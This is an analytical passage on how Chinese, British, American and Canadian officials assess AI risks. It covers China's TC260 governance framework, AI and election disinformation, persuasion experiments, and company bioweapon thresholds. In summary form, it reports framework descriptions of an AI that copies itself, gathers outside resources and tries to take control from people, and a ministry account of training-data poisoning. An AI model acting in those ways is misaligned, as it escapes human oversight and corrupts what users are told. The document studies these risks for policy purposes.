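American officials treat China as their main rival in AI. Chinese official documents cover many of the same dangers as American and British ones, including cyber attack, weapons and loss of control, but they start from a much broader idea of security. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the most natural Chinese translation of the AI Safety Institute's name stayed the same when the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

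### The holistic concept of national security

Xi Jinping set out the "holistic" concept of national security in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new party commission. He listed eleven fields, among them political, military, economic, cultural and ecological security. By 2022 official study materials listed twenty, including AI and data.

Of these fields, according to The Diplomat (2025), the people's security is the final aim, but political security is the "fundamental task", which means upholding the Communist Party's absolute leadership and the socialist system. The UK scores emergencies on seven dimensions, which include human welfare and the economy but not the survival of the governing party. In China, a technology that injured nobody could still be a serious security problem if it weakened the party's hold on public opinion.

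China treats AI-generated text and images as a matter of national security, whatever their use. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism or terrorism, or damages the country's image, as well as pornography and false information. Even an accurate answer can break these rules. Chinese regulators would consider a chatbot's full account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown a security threat, but British officials would not.

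A technical document from February 2024 requires developers to test a model before launch with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns violations of core socialist values. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and culture, so a developer cannot comply by making the model avoid politics altogether.

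In May 2025 China published its first white paper on national security. The Chinese government (2025) presented it as a way to explain its thinking and share its "experience and achievements", so the paper is a statement of doctrine rather than an assessment of how likely particular dangers are. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argued in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* that the white paper promotes the Chinese Communist Party's ideas about security to the rest of the world.

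The white paper also opposes "overstretching the concept of national security", even though the Chinese government's own concept includes culture and the deep sea. The objection seems to be about foreign policy. The paper rejects coercion "in the name of security" in the same passage, and Chinese officials regularly describe American restrictions on chip sales in those terms.

### The governance framework and its second version

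The most detailed official list of AI dangers comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which sets China's cybersecurity standards. It released *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to carry out a global AI governance initiative Xi had announced the year before. The framework is guidance and does not bind companies.

TC260 divided the risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself:

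- risks from models and algorithms, such as bias, unreliable output and decisions that nobody can explain
- risks from data, such as illegal collection, leaks and poisoned training material
- risks from AI systems, such as backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure and interruptions to the supply chain

Risks in application depend on how people use the technology:

- cyberspace risks, such as harmful content, deception and AI-assisted hacking
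- real-world risks, such as crime, accidents and help with weapons
- cognitive risks, meaning effects on what people see and believe
- ethical risks, such as discrimination, disruption of the social order and, eventually, loss of control

The division resembles the American one between attacks that use AI and failures in its design, but the Chinese categories cover more of AI's effects on how people think. "Cognitive risks" include recommendation systems that show users only what they already like and "cognitive warfare", in which someone uses AI to spread propaganda, interfere in another country's affairs and undermine its social system.

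TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. It kept the overall structure but classified risks in more detail and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, described the change as a move from a static list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life.

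| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main division | Inherent risks; risks in application | The same two groups, plus risks that derive from application, such as effects on jobs and on society |
| Weapons | AI reduces the expertise that non-experts need for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | A separate warning that extremists could use AI to retrieve weapons knowledge, making existing controls ineffective |
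| Loss of control | The last of the ethical risks, as a future possibility | A derived risk that could follow a sudden jump in ability, and the subject of a new governing principle |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Criminals can also adapt open models into malicious ones |
| Grading | None | Five levels, based on a system's use, ability and scale |

The gravest dangers were already in version 1.0, which described an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. But TC260 listed this last, after discrimination and changes to the social order. The new principle in version 2.0 is to prevent loss of control that could threaten human survival, and to keep AI under human control at all times. That is stronger than the UK's 2023 wording on existential risk.

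The Chinese account of how control might fail is less careful than the one in the British discussion paper of 2023, which did not assume a conscious machine. TC260 listed self-awareness alongside self-copying and the pursuit of power, although a system could do both without being self-aware. Chinese officials also use the phrase "loss of control" loosely. In the heading of the weapons entry in version 2.0, for example, it means that authorities lose control of dangerous knowledge, not of an AI system. Counting uses of the phrase would therefore exaggerate China's concern about rogue AI.

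Neither version of the framework gives likelihoods, deadlines or worked scenarios, so nobody can grade its accuracy as they can with the NCSC's forecasts. The five levels in version 2.0 classify AI systems and their uses, and the highest level does not mean that a disaster is probable.

### Emergency planning and the Ministry of State Security

In February 2025 China revised its national emergency response plan, the general plan under which departments and provinces prepare for disasters. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, wrote in Time that August that the plan listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyber attacks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems for risk warning and emergency response.

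The mention of AI in China's general plan goes further than the British register, which had no entry for AI. But the plan does not set out an AI scenario, and a Chinese department that tried to write one would face the same difficulties as British officials.

The Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence, foreign espionage and the protection of the political system, issues public warnings. Since August 2023 it has published them on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Some of its posts on AI are about employees who paste confidential research into chatbots. In others, it accuses hostile forces abroad of making deepfakes to mislead the Chinese public.

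In a post of 5 August 2025, the ministry described data poisoning, in which false or harmful material gets into the text that a model learns from. It said that some of this material is fabricated deliberately and some is repeated from unreliable websites. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text was false, and by 7.2% when 0.001% was false. It also described a cycle it called recursive pollution, in which a model trained on false text produces more of it, people publish that output online, and developers train the next model on it.

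The ministry said that false information could, for example, cause abnormal movements in share prices, mislead public opinion and cause panic, or lead a medical system to suggest the wrong treatment. It recommended stricter supervision of data at the source, risk assessments throughout a model's use, and regular cleaning of contaminated data.

The ministry's technical warning is sound. A study in *Nature Medicine* that year, by Daniel Alber and colleagues, also found that tiny amounts of medical misinformation made models more likely to give harmful answers. But the ministry did not identify the research it cited or say whether "11.2%" meant percentage points or a proportional rise, which might be very small. An experiment with medical text is also weak evidence about share prices. The ministry described no actual attack and named no culprit, so the post supports better checks on data but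 does not show that anyone had tried to poison a Chinese model.

British officials had also listed corrupted training data as a danger in 2023, but China defines corruption differently. The 2024 technical document requires developers to reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, and "illegal" includes political speech that the Communist Party forbids. Developers therefore use the same procedure to remove false medical advice and criticism of the government.

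### Is Beijing serious about catastrophic risk?

Some analysts think Chinese concern about catastrophe is genuine. Sheehan and Singer (2025) wrote in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that version 2.0 shows how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the dangers. They found growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control over AI, alongside the party's constant attention to "information content". Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government wrote the framework with research organisations and leading companies, so it probably reflects what Chinese specialists believe.

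The passage on open models is especially good evidence that Chinese officials cared about more than the country's image. They warned that criminals could misuse open-weight models, even though Chinese companies are among the main suppliers and China gains influence when foreigners adopt their models. The ARTEX attacks, many of which used Chinese models, later confirmed the warning.

Tse thinks China's actions support the same view. He pointed out that regulators require safety assessments before generative AI services launch and had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market. He knows Chinese policy well, but his firm promotes international cooperation on AI safety and benefits if foreigners believe China is a willing partner. The removals are weak evidence for his argument because they came from a campaign against harms such as "undressing" apps, voice cloning and unlabelled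 AI content, which are real but not catastrophic.

The sceptical view is that China talks about catastrophe for diplomatic reasons and mainly enforces control of content. China has gained a good deal from talking about AI risk. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun has called for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That would give China more influence than an arrangement led by Washington. An expert quoted in China Daily praised version 2.0 for aligning with international norms and offering "a China solution". In November 2026 China and Australia agreed to start a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

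The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to AISI, was formed in early 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions. It has done more to represent China in international discussions than to test models for the state.

The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that the rules are stricter about political content than about dangerous capabilities. Developers have to meet numerical targets for political content or risk losing permission to operate. The same 2024 document also calls for attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

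These readings can both be true, because governments often promote a sincere concern when it is also useful to them. Xi made his remarks to the Politburo, a domestic audience, so diplomacy alone is unlikely to explain them. On the evidence so far, Chinese experts and some leaders take the catastrophic risks seriously, but they have not made companies do much about them. Mandatory tests of whether AI systems help with weapons or behave uncontrollably would be much better evidence of serious concern than another framework. Weak enforcement alone does not prove that China is insincere, since the American government had similarly weak rules in 2025, when its testing was voluntary.

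### Dangers that only one side names

The first framework includes a supply chain risk that no British or American assessment contains. Under risks from AI systems, TC260 wrote that certain countries disrupt the global supply chain with technology barriers and export restrictions, which could cut off chips, software and tools. It did not name the United States, but the description fits American policy.

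Unlike most of the dangers in the framework, this one is already real. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers. The same day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Washington sees the restrictions as protection against Chinese military power, so each government counts the other's security policy among the dangers it faces.

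Chinese officials also worry about ideological infiltration, the spread of foreign political ideas that could weaken support for the party. A foreign model may spread such ideas without any hostile plan, because its developers trained it on text from more open societies. Western governments also accuse foreign states of using AI for propaganda, but they usually object to deception, such as a fake video or a false identity. Under Chinese rules, an open and truthful argument can also count as an attack.

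Western documents describe some dangers that have no real equivalent in Chinese ones, such as the pursuit of critics abroad, state surveillance, interference in democracy and the copying of American models by Chinese companies. The Chinese framework covers privacy and the theft of models, but mainly as problems that companies and criminals cause. It does not discuss how the state itself might use AI against citizens. That subject is awkward for any government, and British officials also gave domestic state surveillance little attention.

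### The US–China dialogue of 2026

China and the United States held talks on AI in New York in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry calling this the first such dialogue under the trade mechanism. Chinese officials had already discussed AI with the Biden administration in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not lead to a continuing series of meetings.

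Days after the New York talks, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

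Chinese officials did not use the American name. Guo called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", the name China had used in Geneva two years earlier. The Chinese name describes the subject better, because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and a reader of the American name might wrongly think that the talks concern only such systems.

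The agreement left most practical questions open. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which the Medicare intrusion in Australia would probably not have met.

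A commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, was more specific than either government. It argued that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and what behaviour amounts to serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. The commentary is not an official position, though it cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It is also evidence that China does not raise loss of control only for show, since enforceable reporting would require Beijing to disclose embarrassing failures by its own companies.

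US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had said that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he added that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned people to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

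Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this commitment does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, which the White House did put in writing, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

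The two governments then confirmed that they would hold their next dialogue on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposed that the talks move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. Public reports do not make clear whether the meeting took place. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, had said that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

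## Disinformation: official warnings and the elections that tested them

Elections have known dates and are closely observed, so warnings about them can soon be checked. Between 2023 and 2025, British, Canadian and American officials all warned that AI would help people deceive voters with forgeries, false stories and fake accounts. Chinese officials also treat truthful political criticism as a danger. The Western officials' main forecasts did not say that AI would decide who won, but some commentators went much further. *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, collects such predictions, including one from 2023 of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

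### What officials predicted

In its October 2023 paper on generative AI, the UK government wrote that synthetic media (content made by AI) "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, and that this risked lowering trust in government and increasing polarisation and extremism. It expected political risks to match digital ones by 2025 and highlighted "hyper-targeted" messages.

Canadian forecasts were easier to check. In *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2023), the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, judged that AI-made content about national elections would almost certainly increase over the next two years (a 90–99% chance on the Canadian scale). It thought it very likely (75–89%) that foreign adversaries or politically motivated hackers would use generative AI to influence voters before the next federal election.

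The Communications Security Establishment updated its forecasts in March 2025, shortly before that election. *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) called it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the integrity of the vote. The report's summary equates this with a chance of roughly 10–30%, while its scale gives 10–24%, and either range is high for such a serious outcome.

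American officials published a series of updates before the November 2024 presidential election. In July, one official called AI "a malign influence accelerant" (The Washington Times, 2024). In late September, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) said that AI was improving and speeding up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. It said the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get round the restrictions in AI tools without being caught, build their own sophisticated models, and get the results to the right audience.

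Russia had made the most AI content about the election, including text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China was using AI to inflame arguments among Americans, but not in any specific operation to affect the result. Some of the Russian material used older methods, such as a staged video in which a woman claimed that Vice President Kamala Harris had hit her with a car and driven away.

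By the eve of the vote, officials seemed at least as worried about whether Americans would accept the result as about how they would vote. In its October *Election Security Update* (2024), ODNI expected foreign influence operations to continue after election day and warned that Iran might try to incite violence. On 4 November, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA jointly warned of further operations, particularly by Russia, to undermine public confidence in the election.

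### How researchers counted the cases

The best-known counts come from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, whose security researchers had helped raise the alarm. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) consulted more than 50 experts for *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* and concluded that generative AI could significantly amplify political security risks. The institute's later findings were less alarming than this warning, which makes them more believable.

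The researchers monitored news reports and other open sources for AI-made disinformation, particularly cases that spread widely. TechInformed reports that by May 2024 they had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. They confirmed only 16 viral cases in the British general election that July, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They found far more in the American campaign, but Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) quotes them as calling the volumes "relatively moderate". The American examples included fake celebrity endorsements and automated accounts that imitated voters (intersec, 2025).

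In January 2025 the institute gave evidence to a parliamentary committee reviewing the British election. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell reported "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He gave two main reasons. There was little of this material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. The IET had put the earlier European finding more strongly, writing that the fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the results. Monitoring can support only Stockwell's wording, because an effect may exist without anyone having measured it.

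The Canadian agency counted differently, recording 102 reported cases of generative AI being used against 41 of the 151 elections held in 2023 and 2024. It counted the European Parliament election as 27 elections, one for each member state. The cases included 60 disinformation campaigns, as well as networks of automated accounts and sexual deepfakes of politicians. The previous edition of its report had recorded one case between 2021 and 2023.

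The number of AI disinformation campaigns rose from 7 in 2023 to 53 in 2024, but the share of elections they affected only about doubled, from 14% to 27%. Analysts could not attribute 49% of the activity. They linked 19% to Russia and its supporters, 17% to domestic actors and 11% to China and its supporters. Although national security warnings mostly concern foreign actors, domestic actors accounted for nearly as much of the activity as Russia and its supporters.

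Official reviews after a vote are less common than warnings before one. The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) covers the European Parliament vote. As "Known" in the title implies, such reviews can include only operations that somebody discovered, which is their main limitation.

### What the counts leave out

A count of viral items misses fakes that nobody recognised and those that people shared in private messages. The Canadian analysts thought their total was almost certainly too low. But part of the increase between 2023 and 2024 may have come from journalists and officials looking harder.

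Counts also give equal weight to cases of very different size. Doppelganger, a Russian network, ran about 700 fake websites, but German intelligence estimated that they attracted only 800,000 views between November 2023 and August 2024, or little more than 1,100 per site. Another Russian network released a convincing AI-generated video in which a supposed former pupil accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abuse. According to the Communications Security Establishment, the video received significant attention only after influential American commentators discussed it.

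Even exact audience figures would not show how many votes a fake changed. The usual example of a deepfake that may have affected an election comes from Slovakia in September 2023. Two days before the vote, somebody released a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the election. Avril Haines told American senators, in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, that Slovakia's pre-election ban on campaigning and media commentary had made it hard to expose the forgery. She added that the victim "ended up losing in a very close election". A narrow loss is equally consistent with the fake having decided the election and with it having made no difference. To measure its effect, researchers would have needed to compare voters who heard the recording with similar voters who did not.

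There is no agreed framework for measuring the impact of foreign influence operations, according to *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference*, by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

Deepfakes can also harm candidates without changing any votes, and a focus on election results misses this harm. The Canadian analysts found sexual deepfakes of politicians in at least six elections, and almost all the targets were women. Stockwell reported that British politicians had found such images distressing, and warned that more cases could discourage women from standing.

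### The elections of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) found that people had misused AI in recent campaigns to run financial scams, try to reduce turnout, and spread more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. It also found that some political parties had made the problem worse, as had people who planted false material where chatbots would learn from it or look it up.

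Attacks on chatbots are particularly hard to count. Researchers can find a fake video because it has to spread in public to reach many voters, but a chatbot can give thousands of people the same false answer in private.

The institute's later work extends beyond elections. Its researchers found AI-enabled information threats in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. There appears to be no comparable count for the elections of 2026, including the American midterms in November. When British officials added interference in democracy to the risk register in July 2026, nobody had yet shown that AI had changed the result of a national election.

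### The government's experiments on persuasion

In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, AISI and several universities tested how well AI can persuade people (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation, nine minutes long on average, with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In all, they tested 19 models on 707 issues.

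A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the average rating by 11.8 points, while an August 2024 version, thought to be the same size, moved it by 8.6. How a company trains a model after building it can therefore matter a great deal. Building larger models seemed to matter less. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

Targeting mattered even less. Giving the model information about the participant, such as earlier opinions, age or party, added 0.4 points on average, which casts doubt on the British government's emphasis in 2023 on hyper-targeted messages. Telling models to provide information made much more difference, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

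The researchers also improved a small open model by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading company.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The table gives each human group's effect, in points, relative to a control group that chatted about a non-political subject.

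| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

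The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The written format therefore favoured the AI, since debaters normally speak.

In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This is stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale because participants gave away real money.

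### From an experiment to an election

Someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 50 may vote as before, so a ten-point change of opinion does not mean that ten voters in a hundred switch parties. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. That is a large effect, but it concerned one policy at a time, and voters choose between parties and candidates, often out of loyalties they formed when they were young.

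The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. That is quite a durable effect for a conversation of a few minutes, but a campaign that wanted the full effect would have to reach people shortly before they voted. Its opponents could use the same tools to argue back.

Reaching people is probably the hardest part. The participants had signed up for a paid study, whereas voters can ignore a stranger's message. Suppose a covert campaign holds real conversations with 1% of an electorate of 10 million, and 3% of those people change their vote. That is 3,000 voters, too few to matter in most national elections but enough to decide a close race in one constituency if they all live there.

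Experiments in real campaigns give further reason for doubt. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and changed turnout only slightly.

These results may underestimate conversational AI, because most advertisements cannot answer objections. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* takes a much more worried view than Simon and Altay, arguing that a brief chat with a bot can shift voters' preferences more effectively than a professional campaign video. But such comparisons are not always equal in length. One experiment in *Benchmarking Political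 Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a human-made video of 30–60 seconds with chatbot conversations that could last more than eight minutes.

The experiments show that AI can change people's opinions when they pay attention to it, but not how often voters will pay attention during a campaign. That attention may become easier to get as more people ask ordinary chatbots about politics, because a company or an attacker who influences the answers would already have an audience.

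### Whether warnings do harm

Warnings about fakes can make people doubt things that are true. A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, an advantage that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". The Canadian analysts wrote in 2023 that public awareness of deepfakes could cast doubt on legitimate sources.

Something similar happened to a British candidate in 2024, when his profile picture looked AI-edited and a rumour spread that he did not exist. He received online abuse as a result. Stockwell blamed persistent speculation and exaggeration about AI threats to elections. The case shows how hard it can be for a real person to prove he exists, though it is not evidence that an official warning caused the rumour.

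Some evidence suggests that more suspicion would do harm. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. The Turing researchers also worried that AI threats and the hype around them were "eroding trust in the information environment", according to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024). However, the effect of official warnings is hard to separate from that of press coverage, actual fakes and existing distrust of politicians.

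Officials can reply that early warnings led to useful preparation. Haines told senators that the American agencies had set up a group to check the authenticity of suspicious recordings and images. The UK government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* explains how to report deepfakes and advises candidates to think before responding, because a reply may spread the falsehood. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, point out that people quickly exposed a fake call in Joe Biden's voice urging Americans not to vote, as well as deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president.

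This reply is reasonable but hard to test, because if officials warn of a danger, people prepare and little happens, the warning may have either worked or been unnecessary. Preparation could explain why some fakes reached few people, but it cannot easily explain why those who did see deepfakes often already agreed with their message. That suggests the danger was smaller than many people feared.

The wording of a warning probably matters. In September 2024, American officials named the countries involved, described what they were doing and said that AI had not transformed it. Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, called this assessment a counterpoint to some of the hype. The British claim about a "large proportion" of online content gave people a reason to distrust what they read but did not help them decide which parts to distrust.

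### Which forecasts held

| Forecast | Term | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023: synthetic media form a large proportion of online content by 2026 | "Could" | AI writes a growing share of social media posts, but officials set no measure | Cannot be judged |
| UK, 2023: political risks become as significant as digital ones in the period to 2025 | None given | Serious cyber attacks, but no proven effect on an election result | Looks wrong |
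| Canada, 2023: AI-made election content increases within two years | Almost certain | 7 disinformation campaigns in 2023 and 53 in 2024 | Held |
| Canada, 2023: adversaries or activists use generative AI to influence Canadian voters | Very likely | A network probably run by China used it against Mandarin-speaking figures in Canada | Probably right |
| US, September 2024: AI improves foreign operations without revolutionising them | None given | Moderate volumes in the American campaign | Held for that election |
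| Canada, 2025: disinformation or AI-enabled activity fundamentally undermines the next election | Very unlikely | No known harm on that scale in the vote of April 2025 | Held, but one election is a weak test |

As with cyber attacks, officials correctly predicted that people would use AI more, but were less accurate about how much it would matter. The British judgement that political risks would catch up with digital ones looks wrong if it refers to election results, but somewhat better if it includes the intimidation of candidates.

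The claim about synthetic media cannot be judged true or false, even with 2026 almost over, because officials did not say whether they meant the share of content published or the share people view. AI could write most new web pages while people spend nearly all their time on pages written by humans. The total amount of synthetic media would also be a poor measure of its political use, since pornography makes up 98% of deepfake videos online, according to the Communications Security Establishment.

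Most of this evidence concerns published material rather than private conversations with chatbots, which AISI's experiments suggest may be the more persuasive use of AI. Judging that danger would require records of what chatbots tell voters during a campaign, and chatbot companies hold most of those records.

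## How companies and researchers describe the same dangers

AI companies and academic researchers also assess the dangers that governments warn about, and their conclusions often seem to conflict. In 2024, for example, American officials wrote that AI could make a biological attack more likely. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to significantly help someone trying to make a known biological weapon. But in the largest randomised trial so far, novices who could use AI did no better on the main outcome than novices who had only the internet.

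These statements are compatible because they answer different questions. The officials asked who might do harm and how to prevent it, Anthropic asked whether a model needed safeguards, and the researchers asked what difference they could measure.

### Two official judgements

In its 2023 judgement on "weapon instruction", the UK government said that attackers might get knowledge from AI but would still need materials and practical skill. It added that AI could make these other barriers fall faster, and that leading AI companies' safeguards varied in effectiveness. It did not say how likely the faster fall was, so readers could not tell how much it should worry them.

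The American counterpart came from the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the office to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It finished the report in April 2024, and the public version came out in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), the office wrote that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving hostile actors' ability to plan and carry out attacks.

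Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes the department's concern that public AI tools could make information about weapons easier to find. Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, but commercial laboratories that customers operate remotely might make it easier to overcome. DHS said gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security made these dangers worse. It was concerned about accidents as well as terrorism, and warned of "unintentional dangerous research outcomes".

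Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, sounded calmer than some of the coverage. She told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that any threat from weapons of mass destruction is "low probability, but high impact". Studying AI had made her "more sanguine", partly because making such a weapon remained physically hard. She did not say how low the probability was, which matters because a chance of one in a hundred would justify very different spending from a chance of one in a million.

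Her office looked for points at which somebody could stop an attacker, an approach she called "pathway defeat". FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists its proposals, which include:

- criteria for keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that AI might learn from
- checks on the customers of high-risk tools and services
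- standards for deciding which answers from a model are unacceptably dangerous
- legal protection for people who report a hazard

Customer checks are worth having even if nobody knows how much AI helps attackers, because a supplier that checks its customers may stop someone who learned from a textbook as well as someone who learned from a chatbot. This is the main strength of the official approach, but outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence, which is its main weakness. When Nover asked which threat was most urgent, Callahan replied that she did not want "to give away too many secrets" and said that the Department of Energy was covering nuclear and radiological threats in a separate classified report.

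### Company thresholds

Companies usually begin with a model they want to release. They test it against levels of dangerous ability that they defined in advance, and add safeguards if it reaches one. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two levels for biological and chemical weapons, and the two companies' levels are similar.

| Level | Ability that triggers it | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background to create a known threat | First applied to a model in July 2025, as a precaution |
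| OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without a person | Not mentioned in the safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help for someone with a basic technical background to make known weapons | Anthropic treats its recent models as reaching it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Taking the place of world-leading specialists in developing new weapons | Anthropic judges that no model has reached it |

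OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) restricts this system to dangers that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something that could not happen without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition covers a released virus but excludes gradual harms such as unemployment, however large.

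OpenAI measures uplift against the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements across successive models are counted together. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, those improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model seeming to add much.
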